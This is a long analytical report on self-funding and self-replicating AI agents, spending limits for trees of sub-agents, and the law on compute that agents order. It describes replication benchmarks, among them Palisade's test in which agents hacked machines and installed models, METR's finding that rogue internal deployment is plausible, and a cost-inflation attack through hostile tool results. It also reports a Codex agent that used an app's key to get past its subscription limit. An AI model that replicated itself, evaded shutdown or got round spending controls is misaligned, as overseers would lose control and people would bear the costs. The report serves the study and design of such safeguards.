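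A small improvement in the success rate can make a large difference to income. Suppose an agent spends four hours on each $200 project and clients pay only for acceptable work. With a success rate of 2.5 per cent, it earns an average of $1.25 an hour, which is less than the $2 running cost in the earlier example. At 10 per cent, it earns $5 an hour. In practice, an agent that failed nine clients out of ten would soon have trouble finding new ones, so it would probably need a much higher success rate.

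The real earnings reported for agents are small or hard to repeat. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post by a user named Benavides, whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. This is roughly ten cents a post, or $1.19 an hour if the agent ran continuously.

Whether that is a profit depends on the model. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, says its M2.5 model can run for about $1 an hour in some configurations, which would leave 19 cents an hour for servers, fees and other expenses. The Codex agents on Steinberger's OpenClaw project would have cost about $4.17 an hour each, even without fast mode. At that rate, an agent would have lost about $500 in the week. Even if the blog did make a profit, a second copy that published another 2,000 posts would compete with it for some of the same readers.

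Some agents have received much larger sums through cryptocurrency. In a 2025 headline, the BBC called Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a wallet, a "crypto millionaire". However, Qu and colleagues point out that most such agents depend on issuing *meme coins*, digital tokens whose value comes mainly from online attention. A thousand copies of Truth Terminal wouldn't attract a thousand times as much attention, so its wealth is poor evidence of what each new copy could earn.

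Payments between agents are still too small to support many copies of an agent. Ling and colleagues' lowest estimate of genuine x402 sales is about $28 an hour, enough to run 14 agents that cost $2 an hour each. Sales at their highest estimate would be enough to run about 1,500.

None of these cases shows an agent covering all its costs for long without human help, and Qu and colleagues agree that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. They argue that an agent doesn't need to be good at everything, since a profit in one narrow field, or for part of the time, would keep it going. This is a good reason to take a single self-funding agent seriously, but a weaker reason to expect rapid growth, because copies would quickly fill a narrow field.

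### How well agents copy themselves in tests

Evidence on replication has changed faster than evidence on income. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a set of tests called RepliBench, which covers the separate skills an agent would need to replicate itself, such as passing a financial service's identity checks, buying computing from a cloud company, copying a model to a new machine and keeping it running there. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60 per cent.

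The tests are simplified and use imitation payment companies and cloud providers where possible. AISI designed them to identify models that probably can't replicate on their own because they fail some of the necessary steps. A model that passes every test might still be unable to complete the steps in sequence in the real world without being noticed.

A score of 60 per cent on separate tasks could mean a much lower success rate for the whole process. If replication took four steps and each worked 60 per cent of the time, all four would work in only 13 per cent of attempts. In the earlier example, if every failure cost the full $50, the average cost of a working copy would rise to $386 and the doubling time to 11 days. Growth would slow, but it would stop only if the average copy lasted less than 16 days.

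AISI also found that the strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing resources and worse at copying themselves to a new machine and staying there. It saw no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. No post title on AISI's blog up to late October 2026 indicates a newer RepliBench score.

A different test from 2026 suggests that copying has become easier for newer models. Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, had agents break into a series of machines and start a working model on each. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts, compared with about 5 per cent for Opus 4, from May 2025. The study was reportedly the first demonstration of its kind (Min, 2026, *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*). But the machines were isolated and deliberately vulnerable (Live Science, *AI self-replication hacks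 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*), and the researchers had told the agents to replicate. Outside experts were more concerned about criminals using agents to automate known attacks.

An agent that spread in this way would take computing instead of paying for it, so it could grow with little or no income. Its growth would depend on whether it broke into suitable machines faster than their owners removed it.

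*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on five smaller tasks, such as copying a program into another container on the same network or scheduling it to restart. The models completed 26 of the 40 model-task combinations. GLM-4.5 passed all five tasks while GPT-5 passed only two, so the results don't seem to match general ability very closely. The benchmark leaves out buying computing and earning the money for it, because both are hard to simulate. The tasks also involve copying the agent's code or a program, which is much easier than moving a large model and getting it to run.

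### Renting a model or running one

An agent built on Claude or GPT can't read its own model's *weights* (parameters), so in Palisade's test, such agents installed Qwen, an open-weight model, on the new machine. The new agent could follow the same instructions but ran on a different and possibly weaker model.

The easier way for an agent to make an exact copy of itself is to keep renting the hosted model. The copy then needs only the agent's code, its memory and a way to pay for model calls.

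| | Hosted model | Open-weight model on rented GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Not needed | Free to download |
| Hardware to rent | A small ordinary server | Enough GPUs to hold the model |
| Cost when idle | Only the small server | The full rent |
| Who can stop it | The model provider or the server's host | The host of the GPUs |

An agent can start cheaply on a hosted model because it pays by the token. If a large open-weight model needs eight GPUs at $3 an hour each, an agent that earns $3 an hour and runs the model alone would lose $21 an hour. If 24 agents shared the hardware without slowing each other down, each would pay only $1 an hour. Self-hosting therefore makes more sense for a group of agents than for a single agent.

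It also takes more skill. In 2025, METR listed setting up inference that can survive hardware failures among tasks that would take an expert more than 20 hours. METR expected agents to fail at such tasks more than half the time over the following six months.

An agent that runs on a hosted model depends on the provider, which handles every request and can close the account. Copies of the agent with the same code and instructions would send similar requests, so a provider that identified one would have a good chance of finding the others. If they all used the same provider, it could stop the whole group at once. The copies could use several providers, but they would need more accounts, and the provider with the best model might have banned them.

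### Would the barriers hold?

Keeping the weights of the best models secret gives only limited protection. AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a closed model became able to replicate itself, a model that anyone could download might follow within a year.

Several reviews treat identity checks as a major barrier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that models can't reliably pass the checks needed to access cloud computing. Grey and Segerie and the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) say much the same. These sources are not fully independent, because Grey and Segerie cite AISI's 2025 RepliBench study and the survey's description closely matches that study's findings.

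Identity checks also stop an agent only where sellers use them. Dogariu and Pouwelse's scripts fund a SporeStack account with Bitcoin and receive a token for renting servers, and the paper mentions no identity check. These servers lack the GPUs needed to run a large model, but an agent that used a hosted model wouldn't need GPUs. It would still need a model provider that accepted it as a customer.

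Qu and colleagues argue that central control would make self-sovereign agents rarer without preventing them altogether. Even if they are right, controls can still determine whether the number of copies rises or falls. In the earlier example, if providers closed copies after an average of 40 hours instead of 60, the group would shrink rather than grow. An agent that disguised itself to avoid closure would probably spend more on accounts and spare servers, raising both *s* and *c*.

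The supply of advanced chips becomes a much bigger barrier as the group grows. A few dozen copies could use a hosted model without noticeably affecting demand, but 1.8 million would need a large amount of hardware, whether they rented GPUs themselves or a model provider ran the GPUs for them. A few companies control most of that hardware. They could refuse to sell, or raise prices as demand increased, which would reduce the surplus that pays for growth.

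### Replication inside an AI company

An agent running inside the company that built it would face few of these barriers. The weights are already on the company's machines, and the agent may already have an account that can submit jobs. The company also pays for the hardware, so the agent wouldn't have to earn anything.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of this possibility, which METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. The main conclusion, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a "minimal" *rogue deployment*, in which a group of agents runs autonomously without people knowing.

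This assessment is more worrying than the one from 2025, but it concerns a different and easier task. A rogue deployment uses computing taken from the company, while rogue replication in the outside world requires agents to get computing and keep it despite opposition. METR concluded that agents could have started a rogue deployment, which doesn't mean that any did. Such a deployment could grow without customers, but it would use chips that the company's own researchers wanted, on machines where the company could inspect every job.

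## Which limits keep delegated computing within bounds?

A company can limit the computing its agents control at four points: the harness, the model provider, the cloud account and the payment. The records differ at each point. For example, a harness can count agents but usually has no price for a rented server. The bank's records show that price, but not which agents incurred the charge.

| Place | Typical limits | What they count | What they miss |
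|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Depth, number of agents, running time | Agents and minutes | Prices, and jobs that outlast the agent |
| Model provider | Tokens or requests per minute, spending per key | Model calls on one key or account | Rented servers, training runs and calls on other keys |
| Cloud account | Quotas, permissions, approval | Machines running at once, types of action, single requests | How long machines run, and model calls bought elsewhere |
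| Payment | Card limits, prepaid balances, mandates | Money leaving an account | Computing used but not yet charged, and machines the company owns |

### Depth, numbers and time in the harness

A harness can block an agent from starting, before it uses any tokens. The defaults in OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* allow five layers of sub-agents and up to five active children per agent, so a full tree has 3,906 agents, including the main one. The sample configuration in the same document sets the depth to 2, which reduces the maximum to 31. It also stops each sub-agent after 15 minutes, though setting the limit to zero removes it.

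Limits on the number of agents or minutes don't set a fixed cap on spending, because the cost of each varies. At the rate the accounting agent ran up its $50,000 bill, a 15-minute limit would still have allowed it to spend about $12,500.

A harness can limit commissioned compute by withholding tools. A sub-agent without a shell or a connection to a cloud account can't launch a training run, even if it is instructed to. Claude Code lets users restrict a sub-agent's tools. Anthropic also recommends routing suitable tasks to cheaper models such as Haiku to control costs, but this lowers the price of each token without limiting how many the sub-agent uses.

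### Why rate limits miss the total

Model providers commonly limit how many requests or tokens an account can use per minute. This limits the speed of spending but not the total. An account allowed to read 2 million tokens a minute with Opus 5.5 can spend $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day, without exceeding its limit, assuming no discount for reused text.

In August, OWASP (2026), a non-profit group that ranks software security risks, published a new list of the main risks for applications built on language models. *Unbounded consumption*, in which an application lacks proper controls on the resources it uses, rose from tenth on the 2025 list to sixth, according to SC Media. OWASP gives the example of a session whose first turn costs about $0.001 and whose hundredth costs about $0.50, because the model processes a longer conversation each time. If the cost rises by the same amount each turn,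 the session costs about $25. Ten such sessions cost $250, even though each request is small enough to pass the rate limit.

An attacker can get someone else's agent to do expensive work while spending almost nothing. The security vendor Invicti reports that the OWASP entry now calls for spending caps, controls that account for tokens, and "circuit breakers" that act on the agent itself.

Forcepoint, another security company, simulated an attack of this kind. A research agent consulted a source that an attacker designed to return a growing number of related topics to look up. With no call budget or depth limit, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. A second agent had both limits and a circuit breaker that stopped the run when the number of tasks grew too quickly. It made one call, which cost $0.02.

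Forcepoint chose both the price per call and the 500-call ceiling at which the demonstration stopped the supposedly unlimited agent, so the 500-fold difference doesn't measure how much such limits save. With a ceiling of 5,000 calls at the same price, that agent would have spent $100. Forcepoint used a simulated lookup instead of a live website and had not yet seen this particular attack in the real world. SC Media doesn't report whether the second agent finished its research, and one call seems very few for that. Still, the simulation fairly illustrates how a limit can interrupt a loop that the agent has no reason to leave.

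Forcepoint recommends a hard spending cap on each API key. This is more useful than a cap on one conversation because it covers every agent that uses the key, including sub-agents. But it doesn't limit spending on other keys. The Codex agent behind the $453 bill, for example, got past its subscription limit by using a key meant for an app.

### A server that outlives its agent

Even a perfectly enforced token cap does not limit the compute an agent commissions. Suppose an agent with a $10 token cap spends 10 cents writing a script and rents a server with eight GPUs for $24 an hour. It spends the other $9.90 reading logs and fixing errors, until the model provider refuses its next call, but the server keeps running. If this happens on a Friday evening and nobody notices for 60 hours, the server will have cost $1,440.

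The cap may even have increased the bill. If the agent was going to shut down the server after the test, it no longer can.

A job is safer with a time limit that doesn't depend on the agent that started it. On a shared cluster, the scheduler enforces the limit set in the job file, even if the agent has stopped. Rented servers usually have no end date, so a company has to add one, for example by running a separate program that deletes any server more than a day old.

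Many companies rely on a billing alert, which normally just sends a message. Let *A* be the amount that triggers the alert and *v* the rate of spending per hour. By the time somebody stops the server, the bill is about

$$B = A + v(t_d + t_r)$$

where *t*_d is the delay before charges appear in the billing data and *t*_r is the time it takes somebody to respond. With an alert at $100, the $24 server, a delay of 24 hours and a response after 8 more, the bill reaches $868. The agent that scanned DN42 spent about $270 an hour, so a 24-hour delay alone would allow $6,480, almost its entire bill.

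A company can have software respond to the alert automatically, which removes most of *t*_r but none of *t*_d. If people have to respond, someone needs to be responsible for doing so. Forcepoint researcher Jyotika Singh told SC Media readers to expect a gap in this responsibility, because security teams rarely watch billing dashboards and finance teams rarely review how agents work.

Cloud quotas take effect sooner because the provider checks them before a server starts. But a quota normally limits how many machines run at once, not how long they run, so a quota of eight GPUs would still allow 30 days of continuous use, costing $17,280 at $3 per GPU-hour. A GPU quota also wouldn't have stopped the DN42 agent, which rented ordinary servers.

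Permissions have a similar gap because they determine which actions a credential can perform, but usually not how many times. Requiring a person to approve each new server would catch an agent that kept creating more, as long as the person kept reading the requests carefully.

A single payment limit can cover both model calls and servers, because it counts money. But even a prepaid balance without automatic top-up is a firm limit only if the seller stops the service when the balance reaches zero. If a bank declines a charge for computing already used, the customer still owes the money. Payment limits also don't apply to jobs on a company's own cluster, because those jobs aren't charged to a card.

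Some contracts move the risk of wasted computing to the seller. Mint reports that Intercom, a software provider, charges customers only for queries its support agent resolves. If that agent gets stuck in a loop, Intercom presumably pays for the computing.

### Ten dollars for 156 agents

A limit on an agent needs a rule for how it applies to sub-agents. If a lead agent starts five sub-agents, and each agent starts five more until there are three layers below the lead, the tree contains 156 agents. If the harness gives each new agent its own $10 cap, the tree can spend $1,560 without any agent breaking its limit. If sub-agents at every layer instead draw on their parent's balance, the whole tree is limited to the lead agent's $10.

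The $10 can be divided in advance. If each agent with children keeps a sixth of its budget and gives a sixth to each child, an agent in the first layer receives $1.67, one in the second 28 cents, and one in the third less than 5 cents. With Opus 5.5, that last amount pays for reading about 11,600 tokens and leaves nothing for writing an answer. The 125 agents in the bottom layer would use up more than half of the $10, and many of them would run out of money while still reading their instructions and files.

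A shared pool is more flexible than separate budgets, because an agent with a hard task can spend what the others don't need. But one agent can also empty the pool and leave the lead agent unable to combine the results, so the harness should reserve some money for that step.

The harness also has to handle agents that spend at the same moment. If $1 is left and all 125 agents in the bottom layer check the balance before any of them makes a 50-cent call, each will see enough money and together they will spend $62.50. To prevent this, the harness can deduct the highest possible cost of each call before sending it, then refund whatever the call didn't use.

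### What a child may inherit

Budgets are one of several things that can pass from parent to child. In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) study memory, tools and the power to stop other agents. They model a group of agents as a tree in which every agent except the main one has one parent. Each agent has a role, such as retrieval or verification, and a set of capabilities, such as starting a child or talking to the user. Each role comes with a list of resources, which here means tools, skills and outside services. A child may start with all of its parent's memory, a selected part of it, or none.

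Cai and colleagues set out three invariants, conditions that must hold at all times:

- **Memory:** a child can access only the parts of its parent's memory that its type of inheritance allows.
- **Resources:** a child can use only the resources listed for its role.
- **Termination:** an agent can stop another only if it has that capability and is either the other agent's parent or the main agent.

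They then tested three open-source frameworks.

| Property | OpenClaw | Agent Zero and Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory stays within its limits | Broken | Partly kept, by convention |
| Corrections reach children already running | No | No |
| Resources match the role | Broken | Broken, though harder to exploit |
| Only a parent or the main agent can stop an agent | Broken | The tested failure can't arise |

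The second row extends the memory condition. Agent Zero and Hermes avoided the termination failure because they have no sub-agents that hold continuing conversations. Cai and colleagues attribute the two systems' better results mostly to their having fewer features. The failures in OpenClaw also appeared with models from five other developers, so switching models is unlikely to fix them.

The tested version of OpenClaw gave sub-agents almost every tool, including the shell, but by default withheld the tool for starting further agents. According to its current documentation, OpenClaw now allows five layers by default. A company relying on the old default could therefore get a much larger tree of agents after an update.

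If a user tells the lead agent halfway through a job to stop spending at $20, the sub-agents already running continue under their old instructions and may exceed the limit. Cai and colleagues propose a shared log of changes that each sub-agent would check before acting. They also propose a registry that fixes a sub-agent's permissions when it starts and prevents its parent agent from granting permissions the parent doesn't have.

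Such a registry works for permissions because sharing a permission doesn't use it up. A parent with access to a cloud tool can give that access to five children and still have it. Money is used up when an agent spends it, so limiting each agent separately doesn't cap the total. If all 156 agents in the tree had a $10 limit, they would satisfy the resource condition, because no agent's limit would be higher than its parent's. Together they could still spend $1,560. To enforce a budget, the software has to subtract what each agent spends from a shared total.

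### Constraints passed down a chain

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a design in which software checks an agent's actions against declared constraints before, during and after they happen. The constraints pass down to sub-agents. Each agent may do only what it and everyone above it are all allowed to do, so a sub-agent never has more authority than the agent that delegated to it. One aim is to prevent what Besanson calls constraint laundering, in which an agent that is barred from doing something passes the job to an agent without the same restriction.

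Some actions also need approval from several parties. A purchase, for example, might need the agreement of the requester, a manager and the finance department. SARC requires all parties to approve unless the designer specifies otherwise.

Taking the overlap of everyone's authority doesn't by itself limit total spending. If every agent in a chain may spend up to $10, the overlap still lets each of them spend $10. Another of Besanson's rules can limit the total by requiring the software to check each constraint at the deepest layer that has the necessary information. A sub-agent normally has no record of what the other 155 agents have spent, so the software around the lead agent would have to check the total.

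The checks take time, and they accumulate with each layer of delegation. In one of Besanson's examples, an agent three layers down inherits twelve constraints. If it can't check them all within its time limit, it must refuse the call instead of skipping some checks.

Besanson tested SARC on a simulated purchasing task, repeated with 50 random seeds, and no action broke a hard constraint. This result is almost guaranteed when perfectly accurate checks run before every action. The results with faulty checks suggest that violations depend on how often the checks fail. SARC also reduced overruns of a softer limit by 89.5 per cent compared with a simpler rule-checking system. Besanson attributes this reduction to slowing the agent down at the right point, which other systems could also do. He doesn't present the simulation as an estimate of performance in real purchasing.

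### Tasks that have to shrink

A depth limit stops a chain of delegation after a fixed number of steps, even if the next step would be useful. In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) describe a system for managing an agent's memory, which they built into a coding agent called Volt. Instead of setting a depth limit, the system requires a sub-agent that wants to start another to declare which part of the task it is passing on and which part it will do itself. If it would keep nothing, the software rejects the request and instructs it to do the work. This prevents agents from endlessly passing on the whole task. Ehrlich and Blackman argue that the chain must end because every step reduces the task.

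If agents have 100 files to check, a depth limit of three would let them pass on all 100 files three times before one of them had to start checking. LCM's rule stops sub-agents from passing on the whole job, but it lets each one check one file and pass on the rest, which can produce a chain of about 100 agents. If each new agent's instructions and background reading cost 20 cents, the chain adds about $20 to a job that one agent could have done.

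The argument that the chain must end also depends on the work coming in discrete units. A list of files eventually runs out, but agents could keep passing on half of a vaguely defined task forever, because repeated halving never reaches zero. The rule also relies on each sub-agent's own description of what it is keeping. Ehrlich and Blackman saw no runaway delegation in their evaluation, which is encouraging, but they tested questions about long texts, not open-ended projects.

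The rule leaves a larger gap in how many sub-agents an agent can start at once. It exempts the lead agent and any agent that splits its work into parallel tasks, so an agent with a thousand items can start a thousand sub-agents simultaneously. A small task can also require a lot of computing. For example, "Run the training script" may be the smallest remaining part of a project and still occupy a cluster for a week.

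Requiring each delegated task to be smaller than the one it came from can at best guarantee that delegation ends. It doesn't guarantee that spending stays low, and in that respect it is no better than a fixed depth limit. A harness could use LCM's rule to prevent pointless delegation and a balance shared by all agents to limit total spending on tokens.

### Uber's caps

Uber used up its 2026 AI budget by April. Lung (2026), in *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget*, reports that the company then limited each employee to $1,500 a month in tokens for each AI coding tool. Employees can track their spending on a dashboard and ask to exceed the cap.

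The cap applies to each tool separately, so an employee who uses both Cursor and Claude Code can spend $3,000 a month. Within one tool, all of an employee's sub-agents presumably draw on the same $1,500, so the cap works much like the common pool. The cap covers only tokens, not the cost of any tests or training runs that the agents launch on Uber's own machines.

Uber's AI spending was stable from April to August, even though weekly agent requests grew 9.4-fold between February and August, according to Mills (2026) in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*. Besides the monthly cap, Uber made several other changes. It sent smaller tasks to cheaper models, showed engineers the running cost of each session, and cached earlier computation for an hour instead of five minutes.

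It also limited interactive sessions to 400,000 tokens, even with models that can handle a million. With Opus 5.5, this would reduce the maximum cost of reading a full conversation from $4 to $1.60, or from 20 cents to 8 cents if the provider can reuse its earlier work. But an agent can still make any number of calls.

Uber says its cost per 1,000 requests on the same model fell by nearly 34 per cent from its April peak. At constant spending, that would pay for about 1.5 times as many requests. The rest of the 9.4-fold growth must have come from cheaper models or happened before April. These are the company's own figures, and they don't separate the effect of the monthly cap from that of other factors.

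### The cost of stopping too early

A limit that stops an agent just before it finishes can waste everything spent up to that point. In Singularity-Bench, a malformed tool call ended MiniMax M3's training run before the script had saved a model, and a spending cap could have done the same.

In an invented example, a finished task is worth $50. Half of the runs that finish the task cost $8, and the other half cost $12. One run in 100 goes wrong, produces nothing useful and costs $5,000 unless a cap stops it.

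| Cap per run | Average gain or loss per run |
|---|---|
| $10 | $15.74 gain |
| $15 | $39.45 gain |
| None | $10.40 loss |

The $10 cap stops the rare disastrous run, but it also stops nearly half of all runs, which need only $2 more to finish. The $15 cap lets them finish and adds only $5 to the cost of a failed run. A company can estimate a suitable cap from the cost of past runs, and should revise it when the tasks change.

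The value of the finished work is harder to measure. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said in May that it was difficult to connect the company's growing use of AI with more useful features for customers. That also makes it difficult to tell how much useful work the caps prevent.

An agent loses less work if it gets a warning before it reaches the cap. It can then save its results, shut down any servers it no longer needs and ask for more money. The harness has to reserve enough of the budget for those last calls.

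## Who answers for computing that an agent orders?

When no cap stops an agent in time, the user normally has to pay for what it ordered, but the law is less clear when the agent bought something the user never wanted. US courts can't hold the agent itself responsible under existing law, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026).

### A contract that nobody read

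The main American rules predate today's language models and come from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted for the states to adopt. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* follows the model text closely.

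The Act calls a program an *electronic agent* if someone uses it to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step. An AI agent that rents servers and the cloud provider's ordering system both fit this definition. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.

Section 9 attributes an order to a person if it was that person's act. According to the official comments, this includes the acts of the person's electronic agent, which they describe as a tool, such as a computer that orders goods when stock runs low. The necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. A user who gives an agent a cloud account and asks it to test a model therefore can't avoid the bill just by showing that nobody saw the order.

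The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 does less. Its *General rule of validity*, in the U.S. Code, prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Other law determines when an action is attributable. Under the E-SIGN definition, available on OpenJurist, a program is an electronic agent if it acts without a person reviewing the action at the time, so a user who approved a general plan that morning is still using one.

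These rules fit a stock-ordering program better than they fit Codex. The 1999 comments attribute an order to "the person operating or programing the machine", and one company often did both then. With Codex, OpenAI builds the software and the user operates it. A seller will normally pursue the user, whose account it can charge, but the Act doesn't settle whether the user can recover the money from OpenAI. Its drafters also assumed that programs stay within preset instructions, though they foresaw that AI might change this and left courts to adapt the definition.

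### When the agent orders too much

Suppose a user wants 5 servers and the provider receives an order for 50. If the user typed the extra zero on a website that gave no chance to correct it, section 10 of the Act lets the user cancel. The user must report the error promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. That last condition is hard to meet with computing, because server hours can't be returned once a job has used them.

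This right doesn't apply if the user's own agent added the zero, because it covers only mistakes that people make when dealing with somebody else's program. The Act leaves an agent's errors mainly to the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake, which helps a customer most when the seller had reason to notice the error. A provider that receives a valid request from a valid account has little reason to suspect one. It might have more reason if an account kept creating identical servers, as in the DN42 case. Amazon reduced the bill in that case, but there is no sign that the law required it to.

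The user could also ask the bank for the money back. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that US law presumes a consumer authorised an electronic transfer if they gave the agent their credentials, even if the agent went beyond what they intended. Under credit-card rules, a charge is authorised if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers the same situation. For business payment orders, the customer generally has to pay if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure in good faith.

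The $453 bill is a harder case, because the user had provided the key for an app, not for Codex's own use. The model provider could argue that a working key is good evidence that the calls were the user's. The user could answer that leaving a key where a program can read it is different from giving the program the key.

The law is least settled between the user and the company that supplied the agent. Visa requires companies that provide agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. As Mondaq points out, following these rules doesn't protect a company from its customers' claims. *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers* (Hill, 2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney warned that terms of service might not fully shield a company whose agent mishandles users' funds, and suggested that consumers might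 sue under product liability law. A court may disagree with the attorney on either point.

Singapore's highest court dealt with a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault, programs on a cryptocurrency exchange had traded at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades and argued that a mistake had made the contracts void. Most of the judges held that the court should look at what the programmer knew or believed, since a program has no knowledge of its own. The programmer hadn't known of any mistake, so the exchange lost. The judges relied on the programs being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. Their test would be hard to apply to a language model, because its developers have no particular server order in mind when they train it.

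The United Nations trade-law commission's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting addresses unexpected orders more directly. By default, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the seller can't rely on the action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the user didn't. This exception would help a user only with orders that also look wrong to the seller. The model law has force only in countries that enact it.

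### A 2026 ruling on shopping agents

In August 2026, an American appeals court considered AI agents that shop for their users, but its decision concerned access to a website, not the contracts that result from the purchases. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products off the site, and sued under laws against unauthorised computer access.

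The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, concluded that the user was accessing Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. Mondaq's *Who’s Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) reports that the court called the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes". The court lifted the order against Perplexity and sent the case back to the lower court, but did not rule out claims under contract and tort law.

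The same reasoning would probably apply to Codex when it rents a server while working from a user's laptop. It would apply less well to an agent that ran entirely on its developer's machines and logged in to the cloud company from there, because the developer's servers would then contact the cloud company's directly.

### Which of the copies did it?

Even when the law makes somebody responsible for an agent, investigators have to find out which agent acted. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) illustrate this in *How to Count AIs* with a story set in 2030. A user accepts Claude's offer to speed up a slow home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on a GPT model and uses cheap Qwen agents to survey nearby access points. Months later, the FBI finds that the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The Qwen agents no longer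 exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the routing.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems. *Thin* identity means connecting an action to a responsible person. *Thick* identity means sorting the agents themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty affects the agent that caused the harm. Copies begin alike but receive different tasks, while agents built on different models may pursue the same goal. An agent may exist for minutes, or for years while its model and memory change. If a court fines one of two copies that share a goal, the other can keep pursuing it and the fine may achieve nothing.

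Arbel and colleagues propose an *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold money, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Its lead agent would hold a cryptographic key and issue limited permissions to sub-agents, such as authority to buy up to $100 of services. Somebody would still have to keep a shared total to limit the sub-agents' combined spending. Sellers would check each permission against a public registry that also names the A-corp's owners. The law would treat anything an agent did with a valid permission as the company's act. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require agents to use A-corps for public-facing actions, because some sellers would rather not know who is buying.

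The proposal's most ambitious claim is that the law can influence what agents do through control over their resources. An agent needs computing to pursue any goal. If its A-corp holds the money for that computing and a court can take the money after a wrong, the agent has a reason to obey the law even if it doesn't value the law. It also has a reason to choose its sub-agents carefully, because one with different goals could waste the money. A-corps that choose badly would run out of money and stop operating. Arbel and colleagues want to use agents' need for resources, which Bostrom treated as a danger, as a way to control them.

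This works only if agents plan far enough ahead to care about losing resources. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which models respond to changes in legal penalties. But a model that reacts to a fine described in its prompt may not react to a lawsuit that might come months after its task ends. A threat to take away GPUs would probably have had little effect on the Singularity-Bench agents that left theirs unused. An agent could also escape the threat by buying elsewhere. Arbel and colleagues expect sellers to prefer registered A-corps because contracts with them are enforceable, but a seller that takes Bitcoin in advance has little need to enforce a contract.

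Limited liability can also leave an agent's debts unpaid. If an owner put $500 into an A-corp and its agent ran up a $6,531 bill, the provider could normally collect only $500 and would lose $6,031. A cloud company can protect itself by demanding payment in advance or a guarantee from the owner, but someone whose network the agent breaks into can't. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital or conceals fraud, and that penalties can't deter harm an owner had no practical way to prevent. They would consider unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it. The deterrence argument is reasonable, but it leaves some victims without compensation.

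An A-corp could also accumulate assets for years before its agents used them against people. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts could monitor and seize assets held openly, that other A-corps would want to defend the legal order, and that governments could tax A-corps' profits. Their reply assumes that the state remains strong enough to enforce its decisions. The plan would also remove one of the main obstacles to a self-funding agent, its lack of a legal identity with which to open accounts. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, which he expected to be useful mainly for crime. He also feared that such businesses would move to the least regulated countries. Arbel and colleagues respond that regulators could restrict their access to American markets and computing.

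### What the training thresholds count

The EU and California use amounts of computing to decide which AI models need extra oversight, but these rules cover few of the jobs that agents order today.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Under the Act's recitals, this total includes computing used before release for pre-training, fine-tuning and producing synthetic training data. The model's provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce serious risks, but can contest the classification. The Commission can also apply the classification to models below the threshold.

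California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. The law covers a person who "initiated" the training, so a developer probably couldn't avoid the law by having an agent start the run.

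The best-tuned runs in Singularity-Bench sustained about 900 trillion operations a second on each GB300. At that speed, the EU threshold takes

$$\frac{10^{25}}{9 \times 10^{14} \times 3{,}600} \approx 3.1 \text{ million GPU-hours}$$

That would cost about $9 million at $3 an hour, and reaching California's threshold would cost ten times as much. The laws count the computing that goes into each model, not the total that one agent or customer directs. The model that Opus 5.5 trained used about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. An agent could train 100,000 models of that size and use more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, but each model would be far below both thresholds.

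Most inference falls outside the count as well. If an agent starts 10,000 sub-agents on a hosted model, the model's developer may have duties because of how it trained the model, but the sub-agents' work adds nothing to the total. Inference can count when its output goes into training. If the sub-agents write training data for a new model, that computing counts under the EU's recitals, while California's text doesn't mention synthetic data. Attempts that a model makes during its own reinforcement learning probably count under both laws.

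### Who has to identify the customer?

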